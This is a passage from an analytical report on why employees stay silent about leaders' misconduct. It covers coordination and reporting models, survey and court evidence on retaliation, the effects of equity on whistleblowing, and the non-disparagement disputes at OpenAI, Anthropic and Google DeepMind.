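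The participants were students who did not know each other and lost nothing by giving somebody a low rating. Willer and colleagues think that the effect might be stronger in groups whose approval people depend on, and weaker if people stood to lose something by attacking others. In a pilot with 18 people, the participants refused to agree when the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine. People may therefore need some doubt about their own judgement before they will join in, but they are seldom as sure of their objections to a leader as these participants were about the wine.

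### Why a lone accuser may not be believed

Someone who reports misconduct also needs to be believed. *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022) models what happens when several people have had bad experiences with the same manager. There are often no witnesses, so a single report sets one person's word against another's. Further reports establish a pattern, which makes a personnel department, board or court more likely to act and the accuser less likely to suffer for speaking.

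Cheng and Hsiaw (2020) give the example of the broadcaster CBS in their working paper. According to press accounts, CBS resisted removing its chief executive, Les Moonves, after a first set of sexual misconduct allegations, but the board ousted him after more people complained. Moonves denied the allegations.

Let x be how bad a person's experience was. In the model, reporting it brings a satisfaction of ωx, which is greater for worse experiences, and has a fixed cost of c. If the manager goes unpunished, the accuser also suffers retaliation of βx. The chance that the manager is punished is γr, where r is the share of people who report. Reporting is therefore worth

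ωx − c − (1 − γr)βx.

Suppose ω = 1, c = 1, β = 0.9 and γ = 1, and everyone has had an experience of severity 1.5. If they all report, the manager is certain to be punished and each of them gains 0.5, but anyone who reports alone loses 0.85.

If everyone's experience were common knowledge, either outcome could occur, as in the shared-punishment example. Cheng and Hsiaw assume instead that people know only their own experience and have to guess at the rest. The model then has a single outcome, in which people report only if their experience is at least as bad as

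x* = c / (ω − β(1 − γ/2)).

The γ/2 appears because a person exactly at this cut-off has no idea how many others will report and so expects, on average, that half will. With the numbers above, the cut-off is about 1.8, so people with an experience of 1.5 stay silent even though they would all gain if they all reported. Cheng and Hsiaw show that this can happen even when the misconduct is an open secret, because everybody may know that nearly everybody has had the same experience and still be unsure who will report it.

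They conclude that people under-report if and only if misconduct is widespread. By under-reporting, they mean that some people would gain, and none would lose, if everyone were readier to report. If a manager has mistreated only one person, better coordination would not help that victim. The 2022 version finds that several remedies can help, including a confidential holding tank for reports, but that they can also fail or backfire, for instance if managers respond by avoiding mentorship of their subordinates.

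The model assumes that accusers honestly report what they experienced. If accusers could agree on a false story, a board would learn less from the number of complaints and would have to ask whether they were independent.

### How a leader can keep critics apart

A leader can prevent a revolt without changing anyone's opinion, by making it hard for critics to find each other or to trust that others will follow them.

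A chief executive can keep critics from learning about one another by meeting each of them alone, thanking them and promising to deal with the problem. Their colleagues don't see them object, so the objections don't count towards anybody else's threshold. Granovetter noted that when people who have acted do not make it public, many others' thresholds may already have been passed without their knowing it. If the chief executive also tells each critic that nobody else has complained, they will come away with a false idea of what their colleagues think.

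Secrecy can also keep employees across a whole company from learning that others object. Management can withhold the results of staff surveys, forbid people to discuss complaints, or organise the work so that teams rarely meet. Employees then have to judge the general mood from the few colleagues they see. If earlier complaints about a leader are secret, each new accuser seems to be the first.

A leader can also make an example of the first person to speak. This takes little punishment, because a lone critic bears all 30 units of harm in the shared-punishment example, whereas 50 critics would bear 0.6 each. In Granovetter's crowd, frightening the person whose threshold is 1 into waiting for one more rioter would be enough to keep the riot from spreading. But people who see the punishment also learn that there was a critic, and those who think the punishment unjust may become more willing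 to speak. Granovetter observed that the arrival of police makes joining a riot riskier, but may also make it more attractive to some people.

Private meetings and secrecy often have innocent explanations. A chief executive may talk to critics privately out of tact, and confidentiality can protect the people who complain. These practices are therefore weak evidence that a leader intends to divide the critics, even if they have that effect.

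### Can these theories be wrong?

These theories can easily explain any outcome once it has happened. If employees stay silent, their thresholds must have been too high, and if they revolt, there must have been a cascade. Kuran himself wrote that an unforeseen revolution will seem inevitable in hindsight.

Researchers can work out a person's threshold by counting how many people acted before them, but Granovetter called this "tautological" because it fits any outcome. A better test is to estimate thresholds in one group and use them to predict what another group will do. David Dozier did this in 1977 with data on how family planning spread among women in 23 Korean villages. He used 18 of the villages to relate women's thresholds to their characteristics, then predicted the outcomes in the other five.

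When the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, Dozier's predictions were far better than those of standard methods, and many were nearly perfect. When they explained less, the predictions were worse than the standard ones. Granovetter advised caution even about the successes, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period Dozier was predicting.

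The timing of a revolt may always be hard to predict, because it depends on small differences between people who are hiding their views. But researchers could test other predictions of these theories while everyone is still silent.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | People speak more readily after seeing others speak | Almost everyone behaves the same way whatever others do |
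| Preference falsification | People are more critical of the leader when they answer anonymously | Anonymous and public answers match |
| Pluralistic ignorance | People overestimate their colleagues' support for the leader | Their estimates are about right |
| Common knowledge | Announcing a survey result to everyone together leads to more criticism than telling each person privately | Both have the same effect |
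| False enforcement | People who praise the leader insincerely are harsher on critics in public than in private | They are equally harsh in private |
| Cheng and Hsiaw's reporting model | Victims are more likely to report when they expect others to | Their expectations make no difference |

The volunteer's dilemma implies the opposite of the first prediction. The earlier finding that employees spoke up more after seeing a coworker do so supports the threshold explanation, but it concerned everyday suggestions and problems rather than attempts to remove a leader.

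An anonymous survey could test the second and third predictions together, provided employees believed it was anonymous. If they supported the leader in the survey as well, and correctly guessed that their colleagues did too, there would be little hidden opposition for any of these theories to explain.

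## What do employees fear, and are they right?

In all the models above, critics lose something by speaking, but the models don't show how much employees stand to lose or whether employees judge that risk correctly. Most of the evidence comes from people who reported misconduct at work or decided not to. Doubts about a leader are often vaguer than knowledge of misconduct, and nobody collects statistics on them, so the figures on misconduct reporting are only the nearest available.

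### How common silence is

One in four employees knew of conduct in the past year that broke the law or their organisation's ethical standards, and a third of those who knew did not report it, according to the Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024). The institute, a British charity, surveyed more than 12,000 working adults in 16 countries, according to Board Agenda.

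Other surveys find more silence. *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, by Wetherell and Pendell of the polling company Gallup, puts the share who report at 40 percent. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions*, which draws on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, puts it at half. The surveys cover different workforces and probably ask about misconduct in different ways, so relying on any one of them would be unwise. Gallup has also found that employees overwhelmingly say in advance that they would report unethical behaviour, which suggests that people overestimate their own courage.

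Few people complain to a regulator. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) estimates from anonymous surveys that at least 1 in 28 American workers experiences sexual harassment at work each year, while only 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge with the federal agency responsible, or about one charge for every 390 people harassed. The others were not all silent, since some will have told a manager. Some of what they experienced also would not meet the legal standard.

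### What people say holds them back

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time business classes. Only about half felt generally comfortable raising concerns in their current job. The subject they most often avoided was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned. One consultant sometimes worked under a senior person she considered incompetent, but did not know how to tell senior management without seeming to complain.

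Interviewees could give more than one reason for their silence. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5 percent feared damaging relationships they relied on, 25 percent thought speaking up would be futile, and 22.5 percent feared retaliation or punishment. The sample was small, and only three more people gave the first reason than the last, so the order means little.

The researchers counted only fears such as losing a job or a promotion as fear of retaliation. This report also counts being shut out by colleagues as retaliation, and the interviewees thought this could do lasting damage. Once people see someone as a troublemaker, they take even an innocent question as an attempt to cause trouble. They stop inviting that person to discussions and cooperate less, and the person's work suffers. A manager can then pass the critic over for promotion and cite the real decline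 in their work.

Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 said that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. The researchers counted these answers only when the interviewee had some basis for them, such as a private remark. Many silent employees therefore seem to know that they are not alone, at least among close colleagues, so pluralistic ignorance is a less likely explanation for their silence. It may still explain what people believe about departments they rarely deal with.

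Some people are silent without feeling especially afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, conducted four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation and then a survey to see whether the findings applied more widely. They identified five beliefs about speaking to superiors that employees take for granted:

- The boss will take criticism of a project or process personally.
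- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages your career.

Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, a summary for managers, quotes Detert and Edmondson as finding that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". Employees may hold such beliefs even when their current manager has done nothing to encourage them. The third and fourth beliefs are that employees shouldn't go over their boss's head or embarrass the boss in public. An employee who follows both can't take a concern about a chief executive to the board or raise it at a company-wide meeting, and can only tell the chief executive in private.

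### Fear and futility together

In surveys that cover both fear and futility, employees tend to cite them about equally often. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 34 percent feared for their job and 34 percent doubted that their organisation would take corrective action. Portfolio Adviser's *Employees 'fear retaliation' as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported* gives the British figures as 40 and 42 percent. Ethisphere (2024) also lists both among the top reasons for not speaking up. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are afraid of their employers and also unsure whether regulators will investigate their tips.

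Fear and a sense of futility are hard to separate because each strengthens the other. Tullock's reasoning implies that an employee who sees almost no chance of making a difference needs only a slight fear to stay silent. That employee might truthfully give either reason in a survey. A feeling of powerlessness could also produce both. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that this feeling played a key role in silence.

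### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The frauds are called alleged because the companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, 7 percent. The researchers credited only whoever set off the scandal, so they counted the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* as the Enron whistleblower rather than Sherron Watkins, the vice-president usually described that way.

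They then looked closely at 27 cases in which an employee had exposed the fraud. The employee stayed anonymous in 37 percent of them. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many told reporters they would not expose fraud again.

That 82 percent figure is well known, but it describes only 17 people, and the paper's introduction presents it as what the employees alleged. Wrongful dismissal suits accompanied 29 percent of the cases with a named employee. In those cases, Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had dismissed the employee for complaining internally or the employee had exposed the fraud in revenge for being dismissed.

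Some of these employees received large rewards. Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, someone who exposes such a fraud can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Three people in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere, and the difference remained when the researchers allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards do not seem to have led to many false accusations.

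In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested the effect of money using three appeals-court decisions that made False Claims Act lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the United States but not others. Courts in the affected areas then received 6.9 percent more of these lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in settlement. Money seems to persuade some people with a real case to come forward, though the increase is modest.

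Dey and colleagues also studied what happened to as many as 1,168 of these whistleblowers. According to the employees' own lawsuits, more than a third lost their jobs, about 16 percent were harassed, and only 21 percent experienced no retaliation. Employees who expect complaints to achieve nothing also seem to be right, because most of the companies ignored the complaint and only 6 percent opened an internal investigation. But people whose employers listen and fix the problem have little reason to sue, so they are largely missing from these figures.

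The long-run consequences were milder. Among 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could follow online, the average person found work within about a year. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52 percent and worse for 10 percent, while 21 percent became self-employed. The whistleblowers' annual income, estimated from the median income of each person's neighbourhood, was up to 8.6 percent (about $6,500) lower than that of similar colleagues who had not sued. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than two decades. But whistleblowers get no reward if their lawsuit recovers nothing, and most people who criticise a leader have no claim to one.

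### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked beyond corporate fraud to 30 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, including several from intelligence agencies. They found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of cases. The higher figure includes cases where the sources left it unclear whether retaliation occurred. Between 20 and 30 percent of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four of the 30 received death threats.

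At least 43 percent of these whistleblowers spoke up despite fearing retaliation, and at least 40 percent despite doubting that anyone would act on what they reported. At least 87 percent appeared to have a moral motive, compared with 27 percent who had a financial one, although a third also seemed to bear a grudge. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers with similar results.

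The result fits the earlier suggestion that some people speak because their sense of duty outweighs what they expect to lose. It doesn't show that those who stay silent care less, since they might have more to lose or think speaking would do no good.

Speaking out harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent of whistleblowers and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Erin Brockovich became famous for her work on a pollution case against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. She received $2.5 million from the settlement and later became a clean-water campaigner, but she did not work for the company, so it could not fire her.

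Beri and Baker chose their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. People get onto such lists because their reports succeeded and attracted attention. The lists leave out reports that failed unnoticed and wrongdoing that nobody reported. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and think it partly explains why only 13 percent of their whistleblowers sought anonymity. The sample is a reasonable guide to what famous whistleblowers went through, but a poor guide to what would happen to an employee who takes a concern to a manager.

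### Why visible cases overstate the risk

The largest recent survey of retaliation is the Global Business Ethics Survey, conducted by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association for people who run company ethics programmes. It covered more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, according to VCU's *Compliance Corner*. The compliance writer Jaclyn Jaeger reports that 46 percent of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, the same as in 2020. Among the 753 respondents in the British part of the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 29 percent of those who had raised concerns said they had faced personal disadvantage or retaliation.

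Set beside the other studies, these surveys suggest that the estimated risk rises as the cases become more formal or more public.

| People counted | Share with retaliation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| British employees who raised a concern | 29% | Portfolio Adviser |
| Employees in 42 countries who reported misconduct | 46% | Jaeger |
| Well-known whistleblowers | 57–67% | Beri and Baker |
| Workers who filed sexual harassment charges | over 63% | Dahl and Knepper |
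| Employees who sued under the False Claims Act | 79% | Dey and colleagues |
| Named employees who exposed large frauds | 82% | Dyck and colleagues |

Part of the pattern may be real, since a company has more reason to punish someone who exposes a large fraud than someone who complains about a rota. But the same pattern could appear just because cases involving retaliation are more likely to become public. Suppose 1,000 people criticise their managers and 100 are punished for it. Twenty of those 100 go to court or the press, while only 10 of the other 900 attract public attention. Two-thirds of the public cases would then involve retaliation, even though only 10 percent of critics were punished.

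Another kind of selection could make speaking up look safer than it is. People who expect the worst tend to keep quiet, so those who do speak may have kinder managers or better prospects elsewhere. The 29 percent in the British survey covers only people who chose to raise a concern, and the rate could have been much higher among the others if they had spoken up.

Surveys can also miscount retaliation, because people may blame a complaint for a setback that had another cause, and someone whose manager quietly withheld a good reference may never find out. The rates can change quickly. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put retaliation in the United States at 44 percent, up from 22 percent in 2013. In the same survey, a record 69 percent of employees who had seen misconduct said they had reported it, so more retaliation does not always go with less reporting.

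Employees' fears don't look wildly exaggerated beside these rates. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2024) reported that 62 percent of employees saw at least one risk of personal harm in reporting misconduct. Yet in *The State of Speak-Up Culture* (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023), more than half agreed that they could speak up without fear of retaliation. Some people apparently gave both answers, perhaps because they trusted their managers but worried about their reputation among colleagues. We can't tell from the 62 percent figure whether people overestimate the odds of harm, because they can see a risk without thinking it likely.

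### How rare punishment can silence many

Suppose that 20 employees criticise a chief executive privately in one year, and one of them loses their job soon afterwards. The risk is 5 percent. But the other 19 have no particular reason to mention their conversations, so the rest of the company hears only about the one who was dismissed. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* found that people learned to keep quiet partly by watching and listening to colleagues. It also cites research showing that frightened people more easily recall information that confirms their fear. Employees who stay silent as a result never find out whether their fear was justified.

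Even someone who knew the true odds might reasonably say nothing. In the earlier example, speaking up had an expected benefit of $100, and losing the job would cost the employee $50,000. A purely self-interested employee would therefore speak up only if the risk of dismissal were below 1 in 500.

If people stay silent because of what they expect to lose, more of them should speak when dismissal costs them less. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) tested this using large increases in American unemployment benefits. Higher benefits replace more of the income lost with a job, but do not in themselves make a workplace more dangerous or a complaint about it more likely to succeed. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. This suggests that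 the additional complaints were often justified. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, for example because relations with employees were poor. This is the best evidence that fear of retaliation causes silence, because it does not depend on people explaining their own motives.

Dahl and Knepper studied a change in the opposite direction, North Carolina's 2013 cut to unemployment benefits. The maximum benefit fell from $535 to $350 a week, and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. If the cut made people more afraid of dismissal, those with weaker or less serious sexual harassment complaints should have been the first to stop reporting, leaving a larger share of strong cases. The share of charges with merit, meaning that they ended in a settlement, a benefit to the worker or a finding in the worker's favour, rose by 7 percentage points, an increase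 of more than 30 percent relative to other states.

This evidence is less direct, because Dahl and Knepper infer silence from the quality of the remaining complaints. They have to assume that the harassment did not become more severe. If harassers behaved worse because they knew their victims could not afford to leave, the share of strong cases would have risen even if nobody had become more reluctant to report.

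Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) add that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety only where employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. Employees may therefore respond more to what they would actually lose than to a promise that they are safe.

These studies concern complaints to outside authorities about hazards and harassment, and none measured criticism of a chief executive. The complaints often came from workers for whom a few hundred dollars a week makes a real difference. An executive or a senior engineer may stand to lose far more than unemployment benefits could replace, including shares in the company.

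## How do equity, contracts and patronage buy silence?

A leader can discourage criticism without firing critics. Shares tie an employee's wealth to the company's reputation, and a contract can forbid criticism even after the employee leaves. People who hope for money or a good reference from a leader may censor themselves even without a contract. These arrangements also have ordinary uses, so their presence does not show that a leader wants to silence anyone.

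### Shares and stock options

Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units. Employees usually earn it over several years, and the part they have already earned is called vested equity. Some receive stock options instead, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If an option lets an employee buy a share for $10 when shares trade at $12, using it brings in $2. If the share price falls 5 percent, to $11.40, the option brings in only $1.40, which is 30 percent less. Bad news can therefore hurt option holders much more than it hurts ordinary shareholders.

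Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether companies use options to discourage whistleblowing. Misreporting usually overstates a company's performance and so raises its share price, so employees who expose it are likely to reduce the value of their own options. The sample covered 784 shareholder actions involving 663 companies. While the misreporting lasted, these companies granted ordinary employees options averaging 2.49 percent of all their shares, compared with 1.62 percent at similar companies. They also granted more than in other years. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

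These results fit the idea that managers buy silence with options, but they have other possible explanations. A company with an inflated share price may find options a cheap way to pay people, and some companies may have avoided allegations because their staff knew less about the misreporting. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence intriguing but largely circumstantial, and puzzling in several respects.

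Options may also encourage employees to take part in earnings management. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies did more to make their earnings look better when they gave ordinary employees more options. The companies did this through business decisions, which might include postponing spending, rather than accounting entries. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense. Ordinary staff often have to carry out such decisions, so some who might have objected may have been helping.

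### A hypothetical shareholding

Exposing misreporting nearly always lowers the share price. Criticizing a leader could also lower it, or raise it if a better leader takes over.

A hypothetical employee has $1 million of vested shares and no risk of dismissal. As in the earlier example, complaining offers a 1 in 100 chance of a better working life worth $10,000, so the expected benefit is $100. If a public complaint worries investors enough to lower the share price by 1 percent, the employee loses $10,000, which is 100 times the expected benefit.

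Now suppose that a new chief executive would make the shares worth 20 percent more. The employee would gain another $200,000 from success, but at odds of 1 in 100 this adds only $2,000 to the expected benefit, which remains well below the $10,000 loss. A co-founder with the same shares and a 1 in 10 chance of success would expect to gain about $21,000, and should speak. Equity can therefore encourage people with real influence to criticize a leader while discouraging everyone else.

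The calculation changes again if the company can cancel a critic's shares. The last column of this table gives the chance of cancellation that would wipe out the original $100 benefit.

| Value of shares | Loss if the price falls by 1% | Chance of cancellation that outweighs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | 1 in 100 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

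A critic may also cost colleagues money by lowering the share price. If 500 colleagues each hold $1 million of shares, a 1 percent fall costs them a total of $5 million. Concern for colleagues, which was a reason to speak in the earlier example, could here be a reason to keep quiet. Colleagues may also shut out a critic who they think has made them poorer.

Staff at private companies cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange and often have to wait for a sale that the company arranges. OpenAI had such a sale pending when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that locked-up vested equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and a source of stress. Ho was not talking about criticism, and suspected that most former colleagues did not dwell on their equity. People who rarely think about their shares may not weigh them carefully when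 deciding whether to complain.

### What happened when states limited secrecy agreements

A non-disclosure agreement bars someone from revealing certain information, such as a trade secret. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, sometimes after employment ends, and can apply even to an opinion based entirely on public facts. Researchers often study the two together because employers use both to keep workers from describing bad experiences.

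In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr used changes in state law to estimate how much information such agreements suppress. From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped companies from using them to hide unlawful conduct at work. The researchers examined millions of mostly anonymous reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. After the laws passed, average ratings fell by about 5 percent according to the working paper, and about 6 percent according to the version published in 2026, enough to lower a rating of 3.5 out of 5 to about 3.3.

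Other changes in the reviews suggest that people had been holding back criticism in particular. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros", and they became less likely to hide identifying details. Ratings fell mainly at companies where they were already low, so good and bad employers became easier to tell apart.

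The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the secrecy agreements may account for only part of the effect. In addition, most Glassdoor reviews are not voice in the sense used here, because they are written for job seekers, who cannot fix the problem. The closest measure is Glassdoor's section for advice to management, where the amount of advice rose by 6 percent.

Studies of similar laws are consistent with this. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that the press published more articles about affected companies, especially about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles were also more negative and moved share prices more, which suggests that investors learned something from them. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace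 safety and other working conditions improved after states passed such laws. If that finding holds, employers were responding to real problems and not just to more complaints.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI combined a non-disparagement clause with a threat to vested equity. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later acknowledged that the equity provision dated from 2019.

OpenAI's separation letter, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from the news site Vox, told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The exit agreement banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from even admitting that the agreement existed, according to Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed it. Piper also found, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed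 and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

Some OpenAI employees had only a week to decide whether to sign, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, and most did. California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", as Business Insider reported. Companies more often offer extra severance pay in return for a signature, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose pay they had already earned if they refused.

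Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He wrote that he quit after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. On LessWrong, he estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth. TIME put it at about $2 million. If both estimates are right, the family had no more than about $350,000 apart from the equity.

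Kokotajlo wanted to be able to criticise the company later, but he wasn't sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, he accepted the whole expected loss, while everyone who had signed the clause stood to benefit if it became a scandal.

Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as adding that the provision should never have been in any document, that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and that this was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company.

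Vox then published documents that cast doubt on this account. Altman had signed incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, that contained provisions for taking back equity. Kwon and a former head of personnel had signed the separation letter. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took responsibility for how long it had gone on. The signatures make it harder to believe that nobody senior could have known, though they don't prove that the signers read or remembered every provision.

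In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Todor Markov, who by then worked for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied about his knowledge of the practice, Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May 2024, less than a week after the first report. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. That promise meant Kokotajlo would keep his equity. The company also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former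 Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

OpenAI said it never took back any equity, but the threat of doing so still led most departing employees to sign. The secrecy provision also kept them from learning about each other. Those who signed reluctantly could not say so publicly, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for satisfaction with the company.

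The reversal did not remove every financial risk. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the agreements people signed on joining had put their vested equity at risk if the company fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. He welcomed the reversal but warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, its report on the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

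### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that their routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing them since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

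McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention the clause. Another user disputed this, replying that the agreements they had seen clearly forbade signers to tell anyone. McCandlish answered that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and was saying only that everyone could now talk about having signed one. The company would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

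Employers use these clauses partly because a former employee may make unfair accusations that the company cannot answer in detail without risking a lawsuit or revealing private information about other staff. But a clause that prevents unfair criticism usually prevents fair criticism too. If the clause itself must be kept secret, it also misleads anyone who takes the former employee's silence as a good sign.

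### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In October 2026 a similar dispute began at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI division. This time the clause was in contracts people had signed while working there, so they could not avoid it by turning down severance.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. On 21 October she told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. She said colleagues were afraid to speak. "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak," she said, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

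The same day, Andreas Kirsch posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had resigned earlier that month over the same issue. He said the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected whistleblowing. He has also said he raised it in a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. Google replied that employees had dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and that it had strict policies against any retaliation.

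Liguori's interview led other British staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state. Two current employees spoke to the Washington Post anonymously because they feared action from the company, NDTV reported.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the clause no longer applied after employment. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* points out that existing contracts had not changed, and that new hires still could not disparage the company while they worked there. Staff wanted Google to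 amend the existing contracts too, so that they would not have to rely on its assurance.

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a risk to health and safety.

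Section 43J would probably protect an engineer who reveals evidence that a product endangers lives, but probably not one who says only that the chief executive has poor judgement or that Google should not work with armies, because these opinions do not reveal any such failure. The rest of the clause still applies, so critics have to work out before they speak whether section 43J covers what they want to say.

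### Why an unenforceable clause can still deter

One DeepMind employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and thought that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Such a clause could have that effect whatever Google intended.

Let s be the chance that the company sues a critic, L the critic's legal costs, e the chance that a court upholds the clause, and D the damages the critic would then have to pay. If the critic can't recover the legal costs, the expected loss from speaking is

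s × (L + e × D).

Suppose s is 2 percent, L is $100,000 and D is $500,000. If a court is certain to uphold the clause, the expected loss is $12,000. If a court is certain to reject it, the expected loss is still $2,000, twenty times the $100 benefit in the earlier example. A promise not to sue reduces s only to the extent that people trust it.

A company that wants damages from a critic must sue. But if it can cancel a former employee's vested shares, the threat of doing so puts the burden of suing on the employee. The employee would face an opponent with far more money, perhaps without access to most of their family's wealth.

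Few employees can say how likely a court is to uphold a non-disparagement clause. IT Brew (2024) noted that it is often unclear what breaks such a clause or whether anyone could enforce it. In 2023, the US National Labor Relations Board severely restricted these clauses in severance agreements, but its decision did not cover supervisors. A senior manager who has watched a chief executive closely could therefore have less protection than a junior employee who has never met that executive.

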